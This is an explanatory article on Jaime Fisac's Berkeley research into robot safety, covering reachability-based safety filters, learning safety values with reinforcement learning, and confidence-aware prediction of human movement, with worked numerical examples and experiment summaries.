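# Jaime Fisac's Berkeley research on safe robots and value alignment, 2014–2019

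## Who is Jaime Fisac, and what safety problem did the Berkeley work address?

Jaime Fernández Fisac is a roboticist at Princeton University who studies how to keep machines safe around people when the machines' models of the world are imperfect. He began this work in the 2010s as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, where he combined control theory (the mathematics of steering physical systems) with models of human decision-making from cognitive science. The Berkeley research produced a safety framework for robots that learn by trial and error, and a way to compute safety with reinforcement learning (learning to act from a numerical reward). It also produced a method for predicting people's behavior that monitors how reliable its predictions are, and a solution to a game in which a robot works out what a person wants.

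Fisac took a degree in electrical engineering at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid in 2012 and a master's in aeronautics at Cranfield University in Britain in 2013, then moved to Berkeley. In *Safe Robot Learning on Hardware with Jaime Fernández Fisac*, a podcast interview for Robohub, Nash (2019) introduced him as a student working with Shankar Sastry, Claire Tomlin and Anca Dragan. Tomlin works on control theory, with applications to air traffic and drones, and Dragan's lab studies how robots and people interact. CHAI's *Jaime Fernandez Fisac*, a profile from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, credits Dragan and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths with guiding his research on human preferences, and names the graduate students Vael Gates and Dylan Hadfield-Menell as his collaborators.

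Fisac probably received his Berkeley doctorate in 2019. CHAI lists him as a PhD student from 2013 to 2018, but Nash called him a final-year candidate in February 2019, and the author biographies in *FaSTrack* (2021), a motion-planning paper he co-wrote, indicate a 2019 degree. His dissertation appears to be *Game-Theoretic Safety Assurance for Human-Centered Robotic Systems*, though none of these sources gives its title or committee.

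After Berkeley, Fisac worked as a research scientist at Waymo, the self-driving car company, on how autonomous vehicles plan around other road users. He joined the Princeton faculty in August 2020, according to the Safe Robotics Lab, which he directs there. According to his own page, *Jaime Fernández Fisac*, he founded the delivery-robot startup Vault Robotics with a former student in 2023 and has a newer interest in the safety of AI systems that talk with people.

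### A guarantee about a model

Factory robots have traditionally worked inside cages, where so little changes that an engineer can analyse a robot once, before switching it on. In the abstract of a February 2019 job talk at the CMU Robotics Institute, Fisac argued that on streets and in homes, guarantees computed in advance may become invalid when events break the designers' assumptions.

Any safety guarantee of this kind is a proof about a model, which is a set of equations for how the machine moves or how a person behaves. Even if the proof is flawless, the robot can still crash if the real machine does something the equations rule out. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) described the trade-off this creates for a designer. If the designer allows for large errors in the model, the robot may do very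 little because so few situations count as safe, but if the designer allows only for small errors, the guarantee may not apply to the real robot.

Researchers who let robots learn on real hardware had mostly avoided the difficulty by making failure harmless. Fisac and colleagues list precautions such as a trained pilot ready to take over an autonomous helicopter, an empty test track for a car learning to slide, and a net around an aerobatic drone. None of these would work for a robot operating freely in a city.

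Better models help, but Fisac does not expect them to close the gap. "And it's going to show up at the least convenient time," he said in Princeton Engineering's *To guarantee safety, these robots dance the bolero*. At Berkeley, he aimed to have the robot reason about the gap while operating, which required an exact definition of "safe."

### Safety as a game

A system's *state* consists of the numbers that describe it at one moment. For a drone that moves only up and down, height and vertical speed are enough. The *constraint set* contains every state that is not a failure, which for the drone means every state in which it touches neither floor nor ceiling. Fisac and colleagues describe this set with a function ℓ(x), which measures how far state x is from failure. It is positive inside the constraint set and negative outside.

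A drone falling fast one centimetre above the floor has not failed yet, but it is safe only in a weak sense. A more useful test of safety is whether some way of flying the drone will avoid failure forever. That depends on effects that the model of the drone leaves out, such as gusts, worn motors or the odd airflow near the ground. Fisac and colleagues combine these into one term, the *disturbance*, and assume only a range for its value, which may differ from state to state.

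Then they turn the problem into a game. One player, the controller, picks the motor commands and tries to keep the drone away from failure. The other player, the disturbance, picks any value within its range and tries to push the drone into failure. The score is the smallest margin that occurs at any time in the flight, and the *safety value* V(x) is the score when both sides play perfectly from state x:

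$$V(x)=\min_{\delta}\ \max_{u}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell\big(x(t)\big)$$

Each flight x(t) has a lowest margin. The controller chooses commands u to make this margin as large as possible, while the worst-case disturbance strategy δ makes it as small as possible. If V(x) is zero or more, the controller can avoid failure forever, whatever the disturbance does within its range. The states where this holds make up the *safe set*.

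The order of moves matters in games like this. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) sets out a version in which the disturbance player first commits to a strategy, a rule for responding to the controller, and the controller player then picks its commands. The rule may use the controller's present command but not future ones. Exactly one side can force a win from each starting state, so every state is either safe or unsafe.

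*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial from Tomlin's group that thanks Fisac for his notes on differential games, explains why it is right to model wind as an opponent even though wind has no strategy. Whatever the controller chooses, one of the disturbances that could occur will be the worst for that choice. A controller that stays safe against a perfect opponent therefore stays safe against all of those disturbances, including wind.

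V(x) shows both whether a state is safe and by what margin. While V(x) is positive, any controller may fly the drone, even an untrained one. When V(x) falls to zero, the best safe command has to take over. A supervisor that enforces this rule is called a *safety filter*, and Fisac's framework for learning robots is built around one. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), uses the opposite sign convention, so a positive value marks the unsafe states.

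### A drone above the floor

A small calculation, using illustrative numbers, not experimental data, shows how much depends on the disturbance. A drone is 0.6 m above the floor and descending at 2 m/s. At full thrust it can slow its fall at 4 m/s². Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, v²/2a, or 4/8 = 0.5 m. If it brakes at once, it stops 0.1 m above the floor, so V = +0.1 m and the state is safe.

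If a disturbance can reduce braking by up to 1.5 m/s², the worst case leaves 2.5 m/s², and the stopping distance becomes 4/5 = 0.8 m. The drone has only 0.6 m in which to stop, so V is −0.2 m. The state is unsafe even though the drone hasn't touched anything and could still stop in time in most real gusts.

The wider range restricts how fast the drone can descend. With no disturbance, it could pass the 0.6 m mark at up to about 2.2 m/s and still stop in time. With the disturbance, the limit drops to about 1.7 m/s, and a filter has to block anything faster. But assuming too narrow a range is worse, because the drone can crash even when the arithmetic is correct. At 0.6 m and 1.7 m/s, the calculation gives V = +0.02 m, which is barely safe. If the true loss of braking is 2 m/s², outside the assumed range, the drone needs 0.72 m to stop and hits the floor.

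### Why the grid runs out

For the braking drone, a formula from school physics gives V directly. For most systems, engineers have to compute V numerically, using a method called *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*. They cover the space of states with a grid and use the present margin ℓ(x) at each grid point as a first guess for V. Then they work backward in time. At each point, the solver compares V with its values at neighbouring points to find its slope, picks the command that raises V fastest and the disturbance that lowers it fastest, and updates the value. The value at a point can fall from one step to the next but never rise. For Fisac's safety problem, the engineers repeat the updates until the values in the safe set stop changing. The slopes then also give the safe command, which moves the state toward higher V against the worst disturbance.

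The problem is that each new state variable adds an axis to the grid, which multiplies the number of points. With 100 points per axis, a grid over height and vertical speed needs 10,000 points, and a grid over six variables needs a trillion. The solver cannot fill in only the region around the drone, because each value depends on neighbouring values, which depend on their own neighbours. Halving the grid spacing with six variables requires 64 times as many points, as well as smaller time steps.

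Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit at six state variables, which is low for robotics. For example, Bansal and colleagues describe a model of a drone near hover that has ten.

Faster hardware now lets a robot recompute V in flight when its surroundings change, provided that only a few variables describe the robot. Grid solutions used to take minutes to hours, so engineers computed V once, before the mission, and stored it. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solved a four-variable pursuit game in 16 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card, using a grid of about a million points, with 31 per axis. But computing time still grows exponentially with the number of variables. If the time grows only in proportion to the number of points, six variables would take about 15 seconds. Ten would take more than five months, and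 just storing the values would need around three petabytes.

Some systems can be analyzed despite this limit. Bansal and colleagues review methods that split a large system into smaller ones that share a few variables, and they report exact results for some systems of six and ten variables. For systems with linear equations, other methods compute V at a single state without a grid. Fisac instead used reinforcement learning to replace the grid with a learned approximation, which makes the results less certain.

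An engineer can also leave variables out of the model. In the safety analysis for their drone experiments, Fisac and colleagues treated the vehicle as a point mass moving up and down. Any effect the omitted variables have on the drone's height becomes part of the disturbance, so the assumed range has to cover it. The limit on computation therefore worsens the first problem, because the simpler the model is, the more the guarantee depends on a guess about what the model omits.

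### When the unknown is a person

A robot that treats a person as one more disturbance, able to do anything physically possible, would have a strong safety guarantee but be nearly useless. Someone who walks at 1.5 m/s can reach any point within 4.5 m in three seconds, and a robot that had to keep clear of that whole circle would have trouble crossing a room. People mostly walk toward things, so the robot's predictions should take that into account.

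The Berkeley work on people relied on the *Boltzmann model*, which assumes that a person usually picks good actions and sometimes picks poor ones. In state x, the person chooses action a with probability

$$P(a\mid x)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(x,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(x,a')}}$$

Here Q(x, a) is the value of the action to that person, including what it leads to later. For someone heading to a door, a step toward the door has a higher Q than a step away. The denominator sums over all available actions so that the probabilities add up to one.

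The coefficient β sets how strongly an action's value, Q, affects the person's choice. If one action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, a person with β = 0 picks each half of the time. The person picks the better action 73 percent of the time at β = 1 and more than 99 percent of the time at β = 5. The prediction therefore becomes less precise as β falls, with the probability spread over more possible movements. The size of β means little without the scale of Q, since doubling every Q and halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged.

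β has two interpretations in Fisac's work, though the formula is the same. In the 2017 work on value alignment, the problem of making a machine's objective match that of the people it serves, β describes the person, and a high value means that the person reliably acts on their own preferences. In the 2018 work on prediction, β describes the robot's confidence in its model of the person, so a bad prediction may come from a flaw in the model rather than in the person's behavior. Suppose a pedestrian swerves around a patch of ice that the robot's sensors have missed. The pedestrian is behaving sensibly, and the robot's Q is wrong because it leaves out the ice. Under the second interpretation, the robot lowers β, and its predictions widen until they cover the swerve.

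The robot observes the same unlikely behaviour whether the person or the model is at fault. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021) treats these two explanations as one. Its method represents the person's rationality as a hidden quantity, from which the robot infers how closely the person is following the model.

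## How can a robot learn by trial and error without crashing?

In the braking example, the drone's safety depended on a guess about how much a disturbance could weaken its braking. The framework by Fisac and colleagues replaces that guess with an estimate from the drone's own flight data, and keeps the drone from crashing while it collects the data. Fisac and Anayo Akametalu contributed equally to the work, which appeared in a journal in 2019 and builds on the group's 2014 paper.

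Some earlier methods kept a robot safe by restricting what it could learn, for example by letting it switch only among controllers that engineers had prepared in advance. Fisac and colleagues wanted a safety filter that would work with any unmodified learning algorithm and return control to it as soon as possible.

### Learning the disturbance in flight

The learning algorithm controls the motors until V(x) falls to zero, when the filter's safe policy takes over. If the model were exactly right, any command that stopped V from falling would keep the robot safe. Fisac and colleagues chose the command that raises V fastest because it gains some margin in case the model is wrong.

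During the flight, the software compares the drone's measured acceleration with the acceleration the model predicts for the same thrust. Each difference is one sample of the disturbance. The drone has samples only for the heights and speeds it has already flown at. To estimate the disturbance elsewhere, Fisac and colleagues use a *Gaussian process*. This statistical method assumes that similar states have similar disturbances, and it gives a bell curve of likely values for every state. The curve gets wider farther from the data. The new disturbance range at each state is the middle 95 percent of its curve, or the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations.

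The software then recomputes V with the new ranges. Suppose the data narrow the possible loss of braking in the earlier example from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s². The worst case now leaves 3.5 m/s² of braking, so the drone stops in 4/7 ≈ 0.57 m, and V rises from −0.2 m to about +0.03 m. The learning algorithm may now fly the drone in a state that the filter used to block.

The 95 percent applies to one state at a time, and a flight passes through many, so the chance that the range is right at all of them may be much lower. But Fisac and colleagues proved that the range doesn't have to be right everywhere. The states where V equals some fixed number between zero and the drone's present value form a boundary that the drone would have to cross before it could fail. If the true disturbance stays within its range at every point on that boundary, the safe policy can keep the drone on the safer side forever,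 even if the model is wrong elsewhere.

### Checking the model between updates

Recomputing V can take seconds or minutes, during which the drone flies on old estimates. Fisac and colleagues therefore added a second trigger for the override. The software keeps updating the bell curves with new measurements, and if confidence in the old range falls below a threshold, the safe policy takes over even if V is still positive.

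They designed a global and a local version of this test. The global test estimates the probability that at least one boundary of the kind described above still holds. An override based on it gives a minimum probability that the drone will stay safe forever. But the calculation has to consider many states jointly, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once.

The local test considers only the drone's present state, which makes it fast enough to run in flight. It gives the probability that the disturbance in that state is within the old range. The safe policy will keep V from falling at that moment with at least that probability, but this doesn't guarantee what happens later.

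To illustrate the local test, suppose the bell curve at some state had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s², which gave a 95 percent range of ±0.49 m/s². If new measurements shift the mean to 0.3 m/s², the probability that the disturbance lies within the old range drops to about 78 percent, so a threshold of 80 percent would trigger the override. A higher threshold would interrupt the learning over small deviations, while a lower one would let the drone fly further using a bad model.

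### Three drone experiments

Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on small quadrotors in a room with motion-capture cameras and a ceiling at 2.8 m. The model's only state variables were height and vertical speed, and a separate on-board controller kept the quadrotor level. The learning algorithm adjusted a set of weights that turned errors in height and speed into thrust commands.

For the first experiment, they set all the weights to zero and started the drone in mid-air, so it went into free fall. The filter, which assumed a fixed disturbance range of ±1.5 m/s², commanded full thrust and brought the drone to a hover just above the floor. The drone was supposed to alternate between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m, but for a while it hovered at the edge of the safe set, where control switched rapidly between the filter and the learning algorithm. The overrides slowed the learning, because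 this kind of algorithm learns from the results of its own commands and the filter was issuing most of the commands. After about 40 seconds, the drone began to climb toward its target. It never crashed, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following the target, with the filter stepping in only during steep descents.

The next experiment used the whole framework, starting with hand-tuned weights and the same ±1.5 m/s² range. After ten seconds of flight, the software fitted a Gaussian process to the data and computed a new safe set, which took about two seconds. Ten seconds of data was too little, so the new set was too permissive. As the drone flew lower, it measured disturbances close to the edge of the new range, and the local test triggered several overrides that kept it away from the floor. A third safe set, computed from 20 seconds of data, was larger than the first but smaller than the second,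 and the confidence overrides stopped. Throughout the flight, the drone stayed within the final safe set, even before the software had computed it.

In the last experiment, a lighter drone followed a slow up-and-down path with an assumed range of ±2 m/s². About 45 seconds into the flight, the researchers switched on a fan on the floor, aimed sideways and slightly upward, so its effect grew as the drone descended. The drone used some of its thrust to hold its position against the airflow, which disturbed its vertical motion in a way the model did not include. The drone hit the ground repeatedly with the confidence test off, but when the test was on, the filter kept it out of the disturbed region for the rest of the flight.

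The fan experiment is the best evidence for the confidence test, because both versions kept V fixed and differed only in the test. The conditions also favored the test, since the airflow was weaker higher up and the drone could measure it before getting close to the floor. A sudden strong gust at low height would leave little time to react. Fisac and colleagues flew only the local test, so even a perfect record in these flights would not confirm the stronger global guarantee. They deliberately limited the model to two variables and acknowledged that Gaussian processes, like grids, scale poorly.

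### Learning the safety value

Reinforcement learning can avoid the grid, but it normally maximizes a sum of rewards, while V depends on the single worst moment of a flight. A designer could add a large penalty for crashing to the sum. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) tried this with a simulated particle that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The penalty worked only when its size was well chosen, and the particle often failed to steer around two thin obstacles placed in its way.

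It seems simpler to learn V directly. The safety value of a state should be the smaller of its present margin ℓ(x) and the best value the robot can reach at the next step, x′:

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_u V(x')\Big\}$$

The true V satisfies this equation, but so do many wrong answers. If a robot can stay forever in a state with a margin of 1, its true safety value there is 1, and the equation becomes V = min(1, V), which holds for every number up to 1. If learning starts with a guess of −1, the update keeps returning −1, and the robot will treat a safe state as unsafe. A grid solver avoids this by starting from ℓ(x) and working downward, but a neural network typically starts from random values.

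Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, solved this problem for reachability by giving later margins less weight. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, then adapted the idea to standard learning algorithms. Their update mixes in the present margin, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

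$$V(x)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(x)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_u V(x')\Big\}$$

With γ = 0.9, the equation for the one-state robot becomes V = 0.1 + 0.9 min(1, V), whose only solution is V = 1. Updating a guess of −1 gives −0.8, then −0.62, and the value turns positive on the seventh update. Each update reduces the error by a tenth. Mathematicians call such an update a *contraction*. Its equation has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach that solution from any starting guess.

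The robot can now learn V from experience. In *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm, it tries a command in some state, observes the next state, and moves its stored value for that state and command a little toward the right-hand side of the equation. The robot doesn't need the equations of motion, and a neural network can replace the table of stored values. Fisac and colleagues compared Q-learning's results with analytic and numerical solutions, then used learning to find safe sets and control policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. A grid with 100 points per axis would need 10³⁶ points for 18 variables.

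The robot learns from failures here, so it should train in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. The update above leaves out the disturbance, so V describes the simulated robot, not a real one subject to gusts and motor wear. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version of the update that includes a worst-case disturbance.

### What the discount costs

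Discounting can also make a robot look safe when it can no longer avoid failure. Suppose a drone has a margin of 1 until it fails and −1 from then on, and no command can prevent the failure. Its true safety value is always −1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value is −0.8 one step before the failure and −0.06 six steps before it. Seven steps before, it is +0.04, and a filter that relied on this value would let any controller keep flying the drone. With γ = 0.99, the value is still negative 68 steps before the failure but positive at 69, and with γ = 0.999 it turns positive at 693. This error disappears as γ approaches 1, but learning slows down because each update then removes only a small part of the error in the estimated value.

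*$\lambda$-Reachability* (2026), which applies the 2019 equation to humanoid robots, interprets γ as the probability that an episode continues after each step. Under this interpretation, the error is on the dangerous side because an episode that ends early may end before the crash. Hsu and colleagues showed that the error reverses if the robot also has to reach a target. An episode that ends before the robot arrives then counts as a failure, so the discount makes the robot too cautious. They proved that, for any γ, the exact solution of their discounted equation includes only states from which success is possible.

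For the original problem of avoiding failure, Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, criticize the 2019 method for not reproducing the true safe set exactly. They return to summing costs over time, with a cost that is negative in failure states and zero elsewhere. Discounting shrinks later costs but never changes their sign, so the total is negative if a failure lies ahead within the period studied and zero otherwise. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) also proposes an update that preserves the exact boundary, and its results in numerical tests closely match Hamilton-Jacobi solutions.

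The new sum is exact in theory, but it may be hard for a neural network to use. Every safe state has a value of zero, so the filter has no measure of how safe the robot is. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of −1 that is 100 steps ahead adds only about −0.00003 to the total, so a small error in the network could hide it. The equations Solanki and colleagues analyze also contain no disturbance.

### Why a learned value is not a certificate

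Even with a perfect update, the proofs of convergence apply only to a table of values that the robot updates again and again for every state and command, not to a neural network trained on a limited number of samples. Ganai and colleagues also point to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. A positive V from a network is therefore an unproven prediction of safety.

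Hsu and colleagues measured the error in such predictions by simulating the learned policy from each starting state and comparing the result with the network's prediction. The important errors are false successes, where the network predicted that the robot would reach its target safely but the robot did not.

| Simulated system | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
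| Car with a high turning rate | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car with a low turning rate | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Two-car pursuit game | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

A 20 percent false-success rate is too high for a safety system, so Hsu and colleagues treat the network as an "untrusted oracle." They use it to suggest actions but don't rely on its predictions. Before the robot carries out a command, the filter simulates that command followed by the learned safe policy. If the simulation succeeds, the robot may proceed. If it fails, the robot follows the safe policy instead, which passed the same check at the previous step. For the two cars, this reduced the false-success rate to zero, because the filter judges each state by the simulated outcome instead of the network's prediction. A poorly trained policy makes the robot more cautious than necessary but no less safe.

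The guarantee now holds only if the simulator is accurate or its error has a known limit. In the lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fisac (2022) argued for guarantees in this if-then form, with conditions the robot can check while running. The confidence test on the Berkeley drones was one such check. It compared the model with the drone's actual motion.

A simulation is much weaker evidence when the robot has an opponent, because even an accurate simulation may not test the robot against the most dangerous opponent. In the pursuit game, an attacking car tries to reach a target before a defending car catches it, and both cars learn their policies together. Hsu and colleagues took starting states from which the attacker had won the simulated game and replaced the learned defender with a search through 59,049 sequences of moves. In 33 percent of those states, the search found a way to stop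 the attacker. In one case, the learned defender had chased the attacker directly, while the search found that the defender could block the way to the target.

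## How can a robot stay safe around a person it cannot predict well?

People walking near a robot are usually just going somewhere, not trying to beat it like the attacker in the pursuit game, but they may do something the robot's model of them leaves out. The Berkeley drones in the last section checked a model of their own motion while flying. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) applied a similar check to the robot's model of a person.

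Fisac and his colleagues had the robot re-estimate β, its confidence in the Boltzmann model, each time the person moved. Estimating this one number is much easier than repairing the whole model, because a few seconds of walking provide very little data. A model fitted to that data may be wrong about the next few seconds.

### One sideways step

The drone experiments used a model in which a person walks to a goal by the shortest route. The value of a step, Q, was the negative of the total distance the person would walk to the goal if they began with that step, so a detour lowered Q by its extra length.

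The robot considers about ten possible values of β and assigns each one a probability, b(β). When the person takes action a in state x, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the values that made the action likely and lowers the others:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta)=\frac{P(a\mid x,\beta)\,b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'}P(a\mid x,\beta')\,b(\beta')}$$

For illustration, suppose there are only two possible values, 10 and 0.05, and two actions: a step toward the goal, worth 0, and a step sideways, worth −1. The chance of a sideways step is about 0.0045 percent if β is 10 and 49 percent if β is 0.05. The robot starts out 99 percent sure that β is 10, and then the person steps sideways:

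$$\frac{0.99\times 0.000045}{0.99\times 0.000045+0.01\times 0.49}\approx 0.009$$

One sideways step by the person has cut the robot's belief that β = 10 from 99 percent to about 1 percent. The robot now puts the chance that the next step will be sideways at 48 percent, up from 0.5 percent.

A low β has a larger effect the further ahead the robot predicts. The person is almost certain to take the next three steps straight toward the goal at β = 10, but the chance is only 13 percent at β = 0.05.

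The robot regains confidence more slowly than it loses it. A step toward the goal is likely under both values of β, so it only roughly doubles the odds that β is 10. The person would have to take seven such steps to bring the probability that β is 10 back to roughly 50 percent.

A long run of normal behavior could make the robot slow to detect a change. If it started out 50 percent sure that β was 10 and then saw 20 steps toward the goal, it would still be 98 percent sure after a sideways step. Fisac and colleagues therefore let β vary over time. Between observations, the software moves the probabilities slightly back toward an even split, which gradually discounts old evidence. If it moved them 2 percent of the way each time in the two-value example, the belief in β = 10 could never be above 99 percent when a new observation arrived. One sideways step would then always cut it to about 1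 percent.

If the robot is also unsure where the person is going, it estimates β together with the goal, which it chooses from a list of known destinations. If the person heads for a place that isn't on the list, none of the goals explains the movement well, so the robot's estimate of β falls.

### Room for error around the drone

The robot also has to know its own future position. To plan quickly, the software treats the drone as a point that can change direction instantly, but a real drone has inertia, and wind pushes it off course. The method in *FaSTrack* bounds the gap between the planned and actual flight by solving a game much like the one that defines V(x). The drone chases the planned point, while an opponent controls both the point and the wind and tries to maximize the distance between the drone and the point. The largest distance the opponent can force is the *tracking error bound*.

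Engineers compute the bound before the flight, along with a table of commands that keep the drone within it. The drone needs the table only near the edge of the bound. In a simulated example, a drone with ten state variables followed a point moving at up to 0.5 m/s along each axis, in wind of up to 0.1 m/s. The bound was 0.81 m in each direction. The planner enlarged every obstacle by that amount, so any path that avoided the enlarged obstacles was safe for the drone, provided the model and the wind limit were right.

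FaSTrack originally handled only fixed obstacles. Fisac and colleagues extended it to a walking person by checking each point on a possible path against the prediction for that moment. The planner finds every place where the person could collide with the drone, allowing for the worst tracking error, and adds up the probability that the person will be in one of them. If the total is more than 1 percent, it rejects the point and every path that continues from it. As the drone flies, the planner keeps updating the path with new predictions.

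### Forty-eight recorded walks

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people with motion-capture cameras. They replayed each walk in a simulation where a drone had to cross the same space, and compared inferring β with fixing it at 0.05 or 10. They measured the smallest horizontal distance between the drone and the person, and how long the drone took to reach its goal.

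| What the robot's model left out | Distance from the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Similar for all three methods | Similar for all three methods |
| A coffee spill that the person walked around | Inferred β usually kept the drone farther away | Inferred β was faster |
| The last of the person's three destinations | Similar for all three methods | Inferred β was several seconds faster |

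The results support adjusting β, but Fisac and colleagues compared it only with two fixed values at opposite extremes. They did not test a moderate value, such as 1, which might have done better than either. The measurements also come from replayed recordings of people walking, who couldn't react to the drone. The team flew a small Crazyflie quadrotor around a real person only in a separate hardware demonstration.

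In the spill test, the drone with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people than the drone that inferred β, even though low confidence should make a robot cautious. The 1 percent rule may explain this. If a very uncertain prediction spreads the person's position evenly over 50 square meters, any quarter of a square meter has only a 0.5 percent chance of containing the person, so the planner will accept a path through it.

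### What the 1 percent limit leaves out

The planner's limit was supposed to apply to the whole path, but calculating that risk exactly means considering every route the person might take, which is too slow during flight. Fisac and colleagues used the riskiest single moment instead:

$$P_{\text{coll}}\approx\max_{\tau}\ P(\text{collision at time }\tau)$$

The risk of the whole path can't be smaller than the highest risk at any single moment, but it can be much larger. Suppose a person might cross the drone's path at one of three places, each at a different moment, with a 0.9 percent chance of a collision at each. The person can take only one of these routes, so the risks add up to 2.7 percent. The planner still accepts the path because the risk at each moment is below its 1 percent limit.

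Adding together the collision risks at each moment can overstate the danger. If a person has a 0.9 percent chance of standing in the drone's way for three moments in a row, and otherwise stays clear, the sum is 2.7 percent but the true risk is 0.9 percent. *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) still uses the sum, but reduces the excess caution by redistributing the permitted risk among points on the path.

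In *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications*, Altendorfer and Wilkmann (2017) describe the highest momentary risk as a heuristic that misses possible collisions in which the other vehicle has already entered and left the car's space by that moment. Their method estimates how often possible paths cross into the car's boundary and adds this up over time. This gives an upper limit on the risk, so any error overstates it.

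Fisac and colleagues acknowledged that their approximation is optimistic, but said that the drone constantly replans and can change course as the estimated risk rises. Replanning reduces the danger only while the drone still has a safe way out. In their example, the drone's planned path was limited to 0.25 m/s in each direction, while the person walked at about 1 m/s, so the drone could not outrun someone coming toward it.

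The same group later extended the method to several robots and people. In *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018), Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues flew two drones around two people and simulated five robots among ten pedestrians. To save time, the software predicted each person separately. When the two people in the laboratory had to walk around each other, the predictions became less certain and the drones gave them more room.

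This version combines the risks from different people at the same moment, but still doesn't combine risks across moments. If two people each pose a 0.6 percent risk at the same moment, the total is about 1.2 percent and the planner rejects the point. If the same risks come one after the other, it accepts both points. The reply about replanning also depends on a guarantee that a robot with a safe plan now will still have one later, which Bajcsy and colleagues left for future work.

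The 2018 paper claimed that paths would be collision-free "with arbitrarily high probability." The journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), claimed this only "to a good approximation." The weaker claim is more accurate because even an exact calculation of the path's risk would depend on the predictions, and β falls only after the person has done something unexpected.

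### When people react to the robot

The drone's model also assumed that people ignore the robot. Fisac and colleagues considered this reasonable for a small drone that should stay out of people's way, and people who do step aside usually make a collision less likely. On a road, however, a car that expects no cooperation may wait indefinitely for a gap that would open if it started to merge, but it is also dangerous for the car to assume that other drivers will always make room.

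Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, treated driving as a game in which each driver influences the other. The full game between two cars has eight state variables, too many to solve while driving, so they divided the problem into two parts:

- **The strategic game** looks five seconds ahead using only three or four variables, such as the distance between the cars and their relative speed. At each half-second step, the human driver responds to the autonomous car's current move according to the Boltzmann model. The software solves this game in advance and stores the value of every state.
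- **The tactical planner** works out the steering and acceleration for the next half second with a detailed model of the car. When it compares plans, it adds the stored value of the state in which each one ends, so a short plan takes account of what may follow.

In a highway simulation, a car with only the tactical planner tried to overtake a slower driver, then braked and stayed behind. With the strategic values added, the car changed lanes, passed and moved back. The four-variable version first drove up close behind the other car to pressure the driver into moving over. Fisac and colleagues note that how aggressively the car drives depends on the reward its designers choose.

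Extending the tactical planner's horizon to two seconds didn't help, because it still assumed that the other driver knew the car's plan in advance and would adapt to it. When the researchers had the planner rely on this influence over the driver, the car merged too early in one scenario and caused a collision. Confidence also affected whether the car passed. It overtook when β was 1 but stayed behind when β was below 0.3, because a less predictable driver made passing riskier. All of these tests used a simulated driver who could accurately predict the car's next half second. The method covers only two vehicles because the computation grows exponentially with their number.

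*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* uses a similar game in a safety filter. The robot estimates β and whether the other driver is leading or following, then guards only against moves that are reasonably likely under the model. If the driver behaves unexpectedly, β falls and more moves count as likely, until the filter guards against everything the other car could physically do. On real traffic data, this filter was less restrictive than one that always planned for the worst case. But it can still fail if the driver's first unexpected move is one the filter has ruled out.

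Some people don't notice a robot or don't bother to avoid it. In *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025), Amiri and Hosseinzadeh had a robot estimate from a person's movements whether the person was trying to avoid a collision. They tested the method on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot.

### Faster and more detailed predictions

Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, later applied the confidence check to Trajectron++, a neural network that takes account of lanes and nearby vehicles when predicting traffic. When the network predicts badly, their method allows for a wider range of movements. They simulated an autonomous car approaching a recorded driver who made an unexpected U-turn. With the confidence check, the car detected the danger 47 m before the stop line and stopped in time.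 Without it, the car detected the danger only 5.3 m before the line and crashed. The results were the same in a second case, in which a driver ran a stop sign, but two chosen cases aren't enough to tell how often the check would cause unnecessary braking.

The original method was also slow, because it calculates probabilities for every position on a grid. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates 8,192 possible futures for the person in parallel on a graphics card. This produced about 125 predictions per second for one person, 300 times as fast as a basic Python version of the same method on an ordinary processor. Compiling the code for the ordinary processor made it about 11 times faster, so the graphics card accounts for the remaining factor of nearly 30.

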